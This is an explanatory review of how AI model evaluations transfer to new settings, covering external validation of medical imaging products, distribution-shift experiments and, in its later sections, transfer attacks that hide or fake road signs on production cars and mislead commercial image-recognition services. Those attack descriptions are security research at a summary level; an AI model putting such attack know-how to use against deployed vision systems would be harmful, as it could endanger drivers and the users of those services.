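Looking at each paper separately can make the evidence for a product seem narrower than it is. In the 2020 radiology review, only 30% of papers used data from more than one centre, and 15% used data from more than one country. But when van Leeuwen and colleagues pooled the papers on each product, they found that most of the 36 products with evidence had data from several centres, scanner manufacturers and countries. In pathology, four products had external tests on slides from more than 20 sources.

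Several small studies can be more useful than one large study of the same hospitals that reports only a pooled figure. If five hospitals each publish the sensitivity they measured, a buyer can see how much it varies between them.

Pooling studies still leaves gaps in coverage. Suppose one study tests a tool on adults with manufacturer A's scanner, and another tests it on children with manufacturer B's. Together they cover both age groups and both scanners, but not children on A's scanner. If the tool does worse in the second study, nobody can tell whether the patients' age or the scanner is responsible. Pooling also assumes that the studies tested the same version of the tool at the same alert threshold. And it is impossible for more than half of the products that Walston and colleagues found, because each has only one study.

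### Academic papers on robustness

External validation is also uncommon in the wider literature. Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, found it in 18.8% of 213 studies. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI in abdominal radiology, reports a share below 20% among more than 220 validation studies.

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies that reported both internal and external validation of a diagnostic model. They screened 318 records, rejected 211 for lack of external validation and found six eligible studies. They accepted only CT and MRI studies and searched for particular phrases, so their count doesn't show how many such studies exist. The review also contains errors, including a table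 entry that gives prostate cancer as the diagnosis in scans of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. The figures of just under 20% from the two larger reviews are better evidence.

Papers on robustness testing also have gaps. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers that proposed ways of testing neural networks, published in leading software-engineering venues between 2018 and 2022. Seven used models that were already outdated, and 22 used only models without defences against small, harmful changes to the input. None measured whether its tests helped developers improve a model's performance on data unlike its training data.

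Ghamizi and colleagues checked several popular measures of how good a set of test images is, including neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the images activate. On six image classifiers, none of the measures correlated with accuracy on corrupted images, such as rotated or brightened ones. A developer who chose tests by these measures could therefore miss inputs on which the model would fail. The experiment used only CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories, so the result may not hold for medical scans or text.

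Newer counts suggest that the gap remains. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, large models that can be applied to many tasks. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models. For another third, the only evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence because how the datasets are related is generally unknown. Developers had tested 9.8% of the models on data from external sites and 5.9% on data with a distribution shift. Brak and colleagues found that none of the 213 brain-tumour studies reported a robustness metric, such as the loss of performance when noise increases or resolution drops.

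Some tests vary conditions that users are unlikely to meet. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of language models and judged that only 11 used questions or tasks a clinician might plausibly pose in routine work. Most of the others involved deliberate deception, such as prompts designed to elicit unsafe advice. Such tests are a poor guide to how a model performs when a patient's history is incomplete.

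### Why the tests are narrow

The best-documented reason for reusing the same datasets is comparability with earlier papers, which researchers cite when explaining their choice of data. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) used five common datasets and models, following earlier work, so that readers could compare results. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) used three image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because researchers in the field commonly use them.

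Studies often reuse the same few image collections. According to *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026), ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 made up about 40% of dataset uses across 56 papers on altering images. The researchers added some 20,000 pictures from an industry partner, March Networks. These pictures were spread unevenly across categories, as real data often are, whereas the standard collections have roughly equal numbers in each category.

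Wanting comparable results does not explain every narrow test. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models that use tables of records. Of these, 34 used only one or two datasets, yet 32 of the 61 datasets appeared in only one paper each, which made the results hard to compare.

The evidence that access to data limits testing is less direct. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found that nearly half of the applications in 274 papers came from lung medicine, gynaecology and neurology. They attribute this to easily accessible datasets. Antonissen and colleagues similarly suggest that standardised datasets help explain why chest-imaging products have the most evidence of clinical benefit. *From promise to practice*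 names privacy rules and proprietary restrictions as obstacles to collaboration between hospitals. These explanations are plausible, but none of the three reviews measured how much more testing researchers would do if they had more data.

Correct labels take experts a long time to produce. Brak and colleagues cite an estimate that an expert needs 20 to 60 minutes or more to outline the tumour in one set of brain scans. At that rate, labelling 1,000 patients' scans from a new hospital would take roughly 330 to 1,000 hours. A second expert would double that time and would often disagree with the first, since two experts' outlines of a whole tumour often overlap by 74% to 85%.

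Checking text takes time too. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* found that people checked only 2 to 50 documents in most studies, although earlier work had suggested a minimum of 130 for clinical decision tools. Only two of the studies reported external validation. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* adds that clinical validation as a whole is slow and costly. These reviews document the burden but do not measure how many wider studies it prevented.

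Contracts and closed models may prevent evaluators from testing a product at all, but this cause has the least evidence behind it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues asked vendors for product information and received it for 74 of 100 products, which doesn't show how many vendors would permit a test. None of these reviews counted licence terms that restrict testing, so this cause remains unconfirmed.

A method can be hard to reuse even when its code is open. Pinconschi and Abreu (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to rerun published methods for judging whether a neural network is reliable in use. They had trouble reproducing the results with the original code and data, and even more trouble applying the methods to anything else. An evaluator who wants to test a method in a new setting may have to rebuild much of it first.

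Vendors often take part in research on their own products. In 269 of the 545 studies that Walston and colleagues collected, at least one author had a tie to the maker, such as employment, shares or payments. In pathology, only four of 23 publications were independent of the vendor. It is less clear whether this involvement makes tests narrower. Walston and colleagues checked one aspect of this and found no significant relationship between vendor ties or sponsorship and whether a study reported results by patient group. But the sponsorship result is inconclusive, because the estimate is compatible with anything from half the odds of such reporting to nearly double.

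Walston and colleagues also argue that publishing discourages repeat tests. Leading journals favour novelty, and a hospital that checks a product already in use elsewhere has little new to report. It may have to pay to publish in an open-access journal, and many hospitals lack the resources. The review does not measure how many completed tests go unpublished for these reasons.

Products also change while researchers are studying them. Matthews and colleagues could not always tell whether a paper described the version on sale or an earlier one. Of the 15 pathology products with publications, seven were approved before their first paper appeared. In radiology, 13 of the 100 products in the 2020 review had been discontinued or had left the product register by 2023. The reviews also go out of date quickly. The count by Antonissen and colleagues, published in July 2025, stops in March 2023.

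Updates may become easier to make under 2024 US guidance, described by Li and colleagues, that lets makers specify changes to a model in advance and then carry them out without a new submission. The retinal models of D'Amour and colleagues show why that matters, but none of the reviewers counted how often an update had made a published test out of date.

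## Experiments that move a model to new data

In a controlled experiment, researchers hold the model fixed, change the data in a known way and compare the scores. Reviews of published studies show which settings researchers have tried, but they are a poor way to measure how much a new setting matters, because two studies of one product may differ in more than the setting.

These experiments can change one thing about the data or many. If a team adds simulated fog to a set of photographs and a classifier's accuracy falls, the fog is the cause. Moving a model to another hospital is closer to what a deployer does, but patients, scanners and staff all change together, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is harder to identify.

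### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing models on 10,000 new photographs meant to match the original dataset very closely. They took pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the image-hosting site that the original project had used, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model scored lower on the new photographs, but the models' ranking barely changed. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

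Chance cannot explain losses of this size, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one percentage point. The results also count against a more plausible explanation, over-tuning. Researchers had compared models on the same test pictures for almost ten years and may have ended up with models that suited those pictures in particular. The newest models came after the most tuning, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. Each extra point on the old pictures went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models recovered their original scores almost exactly.

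A difference in how workers filtered photographs can therefore lower a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and no product description would include that detail. The team also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, and accuracy on it fell by 3 to 15 points.

### Artificial changes and natural ones

Gathering and labelling new images is slow, so researchers often alter existing ones with software. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that withstand such artificial changes also withstand natural ones. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, simulated snow and tiny deliberate perturbations. The natural ones used unmodified images, such as the re-collected ImageNet and video frames.

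The drop in accuracy is a misleading measure on its own. If model A falls from 90% to 76% and model B falls from 80% to 75%, A loses far more but is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model's accuracy on new data with that of ordinary models that had the same accuracy on the standard test, and called the difference effective robustness. Under the trend that Recht and colleagues found on the re-collected ImageNet, an ordinary model with 80% accuracy on the old photographs would score about 69% on the new ones, so a model that fell from 80% to 71% would have an effective robustness of about two points.

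Artificial tests were weak predictors of robustness on re-collected data. The correlation between robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on the re-collected ImageNet was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. For deliberate perturbations, the correlation was −0.05.

An artificial test can be useful when it resembles the natural change a model will face, but an average over many kinds of corruption is a poor guide to performance in a new setting. Models hardened against tiny pixel changes gave steadier answers across near-identical video frames, which differ in a similar way, but in one of the two video tests they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, a model trained on heavily altered pictures had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

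Later work found the same gap. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for predicting how a model will perform on unfamiliar data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 models. The methods worked on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them, but performed poorly on natural changes. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a similar result for WILDS, a group of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images and tissue slides. Training methods that excelled on artificial tasks still left large performance losses on WILDS.

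The 2026 paper also cites DomainBed, a comparison of 14 training methods on seven image datasets. Most of the gains reported in earlier papers came from inconsistent testing rather than from better methods. So a buyer should be cautious if a vendor's evidence of robustness consists of noise-and-blur tests or the name of a special training method.

### The case for transfer: accuracy on the line

The most encouraging evidence comes from comparing many models. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on familiar and shifted data and plotted one score against the other. After a standard rescaling, the points often lay close to a straight line.

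Across 219 models, scores on the original ImageNet accounted for 99.6% of the variation in scores on the re-collected version. The researchers also trained 162 models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then measured each model's accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region where it did worst. Accuracy on images from the earlier period still accounted for 98.4% of the variation in this worst-region accuracy. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved both scores along the same linear trend.

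Theory alone would not predict this regularity. An upper limit on error like the one Ben-David and colleagues proved allows two models with equal scores on familiar data to differ widely on new data. Where accuracy on the line holds, a buyer can choose between products by their published scores and expect the higher-scoring one to also do better on new data.

A related pattern might let researchers estimate accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek et al.) studies how often independently trained networks agree with each other. Their rate of agreement on new data can also be linearly related to their rate on familiar data. But a deployer with one closed product has no second network to compare it with.

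### A stable ranking can hide a large loss

Three of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested show why the order of the models is not enough:

| Model | Original photographs | New photographs | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, so an organisation that had already decided to use one of them could safely pick PNASNet. But if the task required 75% accuracy, two models would qualify on the original photographs and none on the new ones.

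Freiesleben and Zezulka report the same pattern for two newer alternatives to ImageNet, called LAIONet and ImageNot. They conclude that ImageNet is a reasonable way to track progress between models but a poor guide to the error rate on another task.

A buyer also cannot estimate the loss from a published line, because each new setting has its own. To find the line for a clinic, the buyer would have to test several models on that clinic's data, which is more work than testing the one product.

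In some settings, a model's accuracy on familiar data barely predicts its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new one. Much of the change between hospitals came from differences in how they stain and photograph tissue. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread in scores, so underspecification cannot fully explain it. Training on heavily altered images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

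This exception matters more to a hospital than the near-perfect fits for everyday photographs, because deploying a medical product means moving a model to an unfamiliar hospital.

### Shortcuts that still work in the new setting

Some researchers took accuracy on the line as evidence that models are rarely affected by spurious correlations, links such as the one between surgeons' ink and skin cancer that may not hold elsewhere. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives another medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so a model could score well by detecting the tube.

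Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular tests would not expose such a model. Suppose model T looks for tubes and model L looks at the lungs. At the original hospital, 85% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung show a tube, so T detects 85% of cases, while L detects 75%. At a second hospital, where 80% show a tube, T falls to 80% and L stays at 75%, so T still looks like the better product.

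If both models were moved to an emergency department that takes its X-rays before treatment, where only 10% of collapsed lungs appear with a tube, T would detect 10% of them and L would still detect 75%. Testing at the second hospital could not have revealed T's weakness, because the shortcut still worked there.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a change of data reveals reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They found that most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, which makes those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They suggest building tests around events that disrupt ordinary correlations, such as a pandemic.

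They show that a straight line does not rule out shortcuts, but they do not establish how often deployers encounter settings where a shortcut fails. If chest tubes are equally common wherever hospitals use a tool, T really is the more sensitive product. To find out which situation it is in, a hospital can start by asking when in treatment staff take the X-rays.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several methods of training shortcuts out of models and found that validation scores significantly overestimated the corrected models' performance on test data. On one set of portraits, the version chosen by validation score generalised worse than another available version. Few validation examples contradict a strong shortcut, and when there are only two, a model may get both right by chance.

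### When the average conceals a reversal

Accuracy on familiar and new data can follow a straight line even when some shortcuts fail on the new data, if the cases where they fail are averaged with the rest. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections and the new test images from a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on familiar images.

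The team then searched for a subset of the new images on which the relationship reversed. An algorithm selected images to minimize the correlation across some of the models, and the researchers checked the result on models not used in the search. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these.

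It may seem impossible for a pattern to reverse on most of the data and still hold overall. Take 1,000 new patients and two models, A and B, of which A did better at the original hospital:

| Patients | Correct answers from A | Correct answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| 770 in the subset | 600 | 620 |
| 230 others | 220 | 150 |
| All 1,000 | 820 | 770 |

In this invented example, A is better on average, although B does better on 77% of the patients. A's big advantage in the small group outweighs its small disadvantage in the large one.

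The researchers found reversals in every dataset they examined, but the size varied widely. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New data | Size of the reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | A fifth collection | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | Different demographic groups | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue images | One new hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) |
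| Tumours in tissue images | Another new hospital | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) |
| Everyday objects | A different photograph collection | 800 of 2,656 (30%) |
| Wild animals | A new camera location | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) |
| Objects in several artistic styles | Sketches | 250 of 3,929 (6%) |

In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a university article about the work, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi describes the result more dramatically, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The negative correlations allow this, but a correlation of −0.60 is well short of a complete reversal of the ranking. The correlation also measures how consistently models with better scores on familiar data score worse on the new data, not how much accuracy a patient in the subset loses. That loss could be small,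 as in the invented example.

Three checks make it unlikely that the reversal is purely an accident of an algorithm searching through 71,433 images. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subset is not simply a collection of hard cases. The reversal also persisted, in weaker form, when the researchers searched with one family of network designs and checked with another.

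The affected patients are harder to identify. The subset differed slightly from the full set of new images in sex, race and some diagnoses. For example, the label for "other" pleural conditions applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. A hospital could not pick out these patients from a few columns in its records. It could not easily repeat the search either, because that requires correct answers and hundreds of models, and a buyer usually has only one model.

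### Lung nodules and wild animals

The chest X-ray experiment used models built for that experiment. A study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, led by Thomas Li of Vanderbilt University, instead tested eight lung cancer prediction models that earlier researchers had validated. The models estimate whether a nodule, a small spot in the lung, is malignant. Li's team ran them on nine groups of patients in three clinical situations: nodules found through cancer screening, nodules found by chance on scans done for other reasons, and nodules suspicious enough for a biopsy.

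*Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that none of eight models was best in every setting. AI models that used a single CT scan did well on screening patients but not in the other settings. Models that compared scans over time or combined scans with clinical information did better on nodules found by chance. All eight did poorly on biopsied nodules.

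The models may have done poorly on biopsied nodules because the easy cases were missing, rather than because they had learned the wrong thing. In a screening programme, many nodules are small and plainly harmless, and much of a model's AUROC comes from ranking those below the dangerous ones. Doctors don't biopsy the plainly harmless nodules, so the ones that remain look alike. Li's team also thought that these cases were inherently hard to diagnose. The poor results matter to a hospital whatever the cause, because a better model could spare some of these patients an unnecessary procedure. Like Van Calster and colleagues, Li's team concluded that one external validation is not enough.

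Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray argue in a 2026 *PLOS Biology* article that reliable performance in the training environment rarely carries over to new locations, according to the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*. Their examples come from species identification and medical imaging. A model that recognises cats in stock photographs will do well on other stock photographs but will not be much use for finding cats in the wild. Murray adds that a wildlife model can work badly while appearing very confident. She and O'Shea-Wheller recommend testing each model in the specific situation where people will use it.

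Their examples show that such failures happen but not how often, and controlled tests on camera-trap pictures give more mixed results. When Miller and colleagues moved wildlife models to new cameras, accuracy on the familiar cameras accounted for 88% of the variation in accuracy on the new ones among pretrained models, and 54% among models trained from scratch. At a single new camera, Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation between familiar and new accuracy of 0.89 overall, but −0.77 on a selected subset of up to 1,000 pictures. The subset included partly hidden animals and infrared images, and left out pictures such as those of bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The overall figure could badly mislead a park that mainly wants to count animals at night.

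### Whether more training data narrows the loss

Pretraining is training a model on a large, general dataset before applying or adapting it to a particular task. A model trained on more varied data should meet fewer unfamiliar inputs. In 2020 tests by Taori and colleagues, training on larger and more diverse data was the only measure that improved robustness to several natural changes.

The gains were uneven. The best result on the re-collected ImageNet came from a network that drew on 300 million extra images and reduced the loss from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million images did no better than its standard accuracy predicted. On the paintings and other renditions, however, extra data raised effective robustness by up to 29.1 points.

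Miller and colleagues also found that the effect of pretraining varied by task. On satellite images, pretrained models followed the same line as the others, so pretraining gave no robustness beyond what their accuracy on familiar data predicted. On wildlife pictures, they followed a different line. On breast tissue images, pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable.

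More recent evidence on vision-language models, which work with both pictures and text, looks better at first. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) applied these models to the same tasks without task-specific training, and the reversals disappeared. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.94 for the selected chest X-rays, and the lowest correlation for any dataset was 0.62.

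The researchers warn against reading this as evidence of robustness. Nobody had trained these models specifically on the "familiar" data, so both sets may have been equally new to them. Or both may have been in the training data, since many of the datasets are public. The correlation can also be high even when accuracy is poor on both sets.

Theory gives a reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) shows that when data is noisy and has many irrelevant features, models that score better on familiar data can do worse on new data, the reverse of the usual relationship. The effect appeared in both artificial and real datasets. Larger datasets did not remove it and sometimes made it worse.

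Adapting a pretrained model to local data is a more promising use of pretraining. Xiaonan Shao and Rong Niu recommend this approach in a commentary on the lung cancer study, and Shao cites recent research in which it substantially improved lung nodule models in several clinical situations. Li also advises hospitals to adjust models to their own patients. But adjusting a third-party product requires local cases with known outcomes and either access to the model's parameters or the vendor's help. It also creates a new version of the model, which the earlier studies did not test.

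Pretraining has helped in enough of these tests to count in a product's favour. But the gains range from zero to 29 points, so pretraining cannot replace measuring the product's performance in the new setting.

### Which changes the experiments leave out

Researchers can only test changes for which they have labelled data. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that they covered a small number of natural changes, chosen partly because earlier papers had used them extensively. They did not test how well models handle images from different demographic groups. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) question the common assumption that tests on shifted datasets reflect how models will fail in use. They compare the results of such tests with failures already documented in question-answering models.

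Experiments that hold the model fixed and change only the data also leave out much of what happens when an organisation adopts a product. A hospital may choose a different alert threshold, and its radiologists may start to rely on the tool or learn to ignore it, but a comparison of two scores on stored images includes none of this.

The experiments still help a deployer know which differences to look for. The tissue results give reason for concern about a change of staining method, and the nodule study gives reason for concern about a move from screening to biopsy decisions. The experiments cannot show how much performance would drop at a particular hospital.

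## Attack tests on academic models and on commercial systems

An attacker usually cannot inspect the model inside a commercial AI product. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs a misleading input on a public model and then tries it on the product. The experiments on natural distribution shift tested the same model on different data, but a transfer attack uses the input on a different model from the one it was designed on. When the target is a commercial product, everything around the model is different too.

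Researchers usually measure how well attacks transfer between academic models, because commercial systems cost more to obtain and test. In the few tests on commercial systems, some attacks did far worse than expected from the academic results, and some did better.

### Published attacks on four cars

Most big car brands in the US sell vehicles with traffic sign recognition, in which a camera and a neural network find road signs and the dashboard displays them. Since 2017, researchers have shown that printed patterns can hide a sign from such a network or make it report a sign that isn't there. But they had tested few of these attacks on commercial vehicles, and never on more than one vehicle model.

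Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks that hide signs on four vehicle models from leading brands. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), giving five functions to attack. The team prepared each attack on two public models, which made 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations, and drove past the altered sign three times for each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. With unaltered signs, every car displayed the sign every time.

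Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, but only against the stop-sign function of one car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

| Attack published in | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
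| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The published success rates were no help in identifying the dangerous attacks. The 2018 attack had a published rate of only 18.9%, yet one version of it worked on a production car every time. The 2022 attack had the highest published rate and had fooled an unidentified commercial vehicle in its designers' own test, but it failed on all four cars.

Three runs are too few to establish a rate of 100% or 0%. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues reply that no combination ever gave mixed results, so a few more runs would probably not change the results. This argument is reasonable for the overall pattern, but less so for any single combination.

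The attacks probably did not fail because they were copied incorrectly. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the designers. The rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the models used in the original papers, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% for the originals.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

Wang and colleagues propose that many of the attacks failed because the cars store signs they have detected. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

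With such a memory, a car needs to detect a sign only once as it approaches. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack has a success rate of x at each of m independent moments, the chance of hiding a real sign is xᵐ and the chance of making a false one appear is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

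Suppose there are 20 such moments. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign only 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. An attack that works just 10% of the time at each moment makes a false sign appear 88% of the time. A table of scores for single moments would rank the first attack far above the second.

The number of moments depends on speed. The team drove at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, which takes about 22 seconds, and the cars with a memory needed no more than a second to register a sign, so 20 moments is a fair approximation of the test. At 30 miles per hour, the same stretch takes less than four seconds. With four moments, the 90% attack would hide the sign 66% of the time and the 10% attack would fake one 34% of the time. If the cars need a full second, the slow driving made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be at normal road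 speeds.

Real moments are not independent either. A pattern that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19, and if the attack succeeded or failed at every moment together, the 90% attack would hide the sign 90% of the time. The attack may fail if there is a stretch of road where the pattern stops working. On the model it was designed for, the 2022 attack hid a stop sign in 89% of video frames from within 5 metres but in only 3% from between 15 and 20 metres, and it averaged 47.5% across all distances. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would succeed 5.2% of the time against a system with a memory.

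Accounting for memory can also change which attack appears more successful. The 2019 paper contained both a hiding attack and a faking attack. When Wang and colleagues counted single frames on the source model, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the faking attack. When they accounted for memory, they estimated success rates of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking.

### What the vehicle tests leave open

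Memory cannot be the whole explanation. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and two attacks defeated the stop-sign function, which has memory. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor". When they applied their formula to tests on six academic models, the average success rate of the hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% on the cars. This fits the memory explanation but doesn't confirm it, partly because the formula assumed speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour.

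The team had no access to the cars' internals, so it could not find out why one function was so weak. The manufacturer may have tuned that function to avoid false alarms or built it on an older model.

The team tested four vehicle models with two types of sign, on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park. It tried only hiding attacks on the cars, so its conclusion that faking is easier comes from the formula and academic models. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every vehicle sold by five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four of those brands. It also calls for caution because the attacks that beat one car's stop-sign function had no effect on the same car's speed-limit function.

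### A component's score and the system's behaviour

Other work on vehicles and robots shows similar gaps. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier research in which attacks made a detection model miss more than 70% of its targets but had no effect on a complete driving system. The complete system also tracked objects over time, planned a route and controlled the car, and these later stages could compensate for the detection errors.

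A low success rate on academic models can also be a poor guide to how an attack will perform on commercial systems. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack that causes camera systems following a moving target to get too close to it. The version that transferred best between academic models had an average success rate of only 18.2%, but the paper reports that this was enough to work against commercial products.

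Whether a component's score overstates or understates the risk depends on how the system combines its components' outputs. Suppose a bank screens payments with three fraud models. A thief has to fool all three if the bank blocks any payment that at least one model flags, but only one if the bank approves any payment that at least one model clears. Each model's score is the same in both cases. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, find that the field lacks a systematic account of how errors pass from one module to the next. They propose mapping the conditions under which an error in perception reaches planning, control and the physical movement of the vehicle.

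### Commercial image-recognition services

Cloud services that label pictures are easier to test than cars, because anyone with an account can send them images. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried 180 ways of preparing transfer attacks against services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google that name objects or classify people's gender. The attacks did poorly on average, but some ways of preparing them succeeded consistently.

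The team also checked six conclusions from laboratory studies against these services. One held, two held in part and three did not. For example, earlier work had found that attacks prepared on simpler models transfer better, but against the commercial services, attacks prepared on a model of medium complexity could do better than those prepared on simpler or more complex ones. Earlier work had also found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer almost never transfer, but Mao and colleagues found a success rate clearly above zero.

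A later targeted attack did much better. *S4ST* (2024) reports an average success rate of 69.6% against services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, and 91.7% when the researchers prepared the attack on several models at once. Unaltered pictures tested on Baidu's service never produced the chosen wrong labels, so the attack was responsible for them.

These rates depend on what counts as success, which is harder to define for a product than for an academic model. An academic classifier usually gives one answer from a fixed list, but a commercial service may return several labels in its own vocabulary. Amazon's service, for example, labelled a handwritten zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", none of which is exactly right or wrong. *S4ST* counts an attack as successful if the wrong label the attacker chose, or a close equivalent, appears anywhere among the labels returned, even if the correct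 label is there too. For a company that searches photographs for forbidden items, a missing correct label could be a serious failure, much worse than an extra wrong one.

### The attackers that companies face

Tests like these assume an attacker with certain knowledge and access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares such assumptions with practice, using an April–July 2023 survey of 271 people who worked on AI in industry. Many attack papers give the attacker full knowledge of the model, but only 4.1% of respondents described a system that gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs. Another 34.6% described one that outsiders could attack through black-box access.

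Even black-box attacks often assume unusual access. Some work by sending many slightly different inputs and watching how the output changes, so the number of inputs an outsider can send matters. Grosse and colleagues compared their answers with a survey of papers on such attacks:

| Inputs an outsider can send | Share of respondents | Papers that assume this number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
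| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 11 |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Eight papers assume between 100 and 1,000 inputs, a range that fewer than 5% of respondents reported. An attack that needs 1,000 inputs also works where the limit is higher or absent, so the mismatch is smaller than that figure suggests. The rows above 1,000 add up to 24.1% of respondents.

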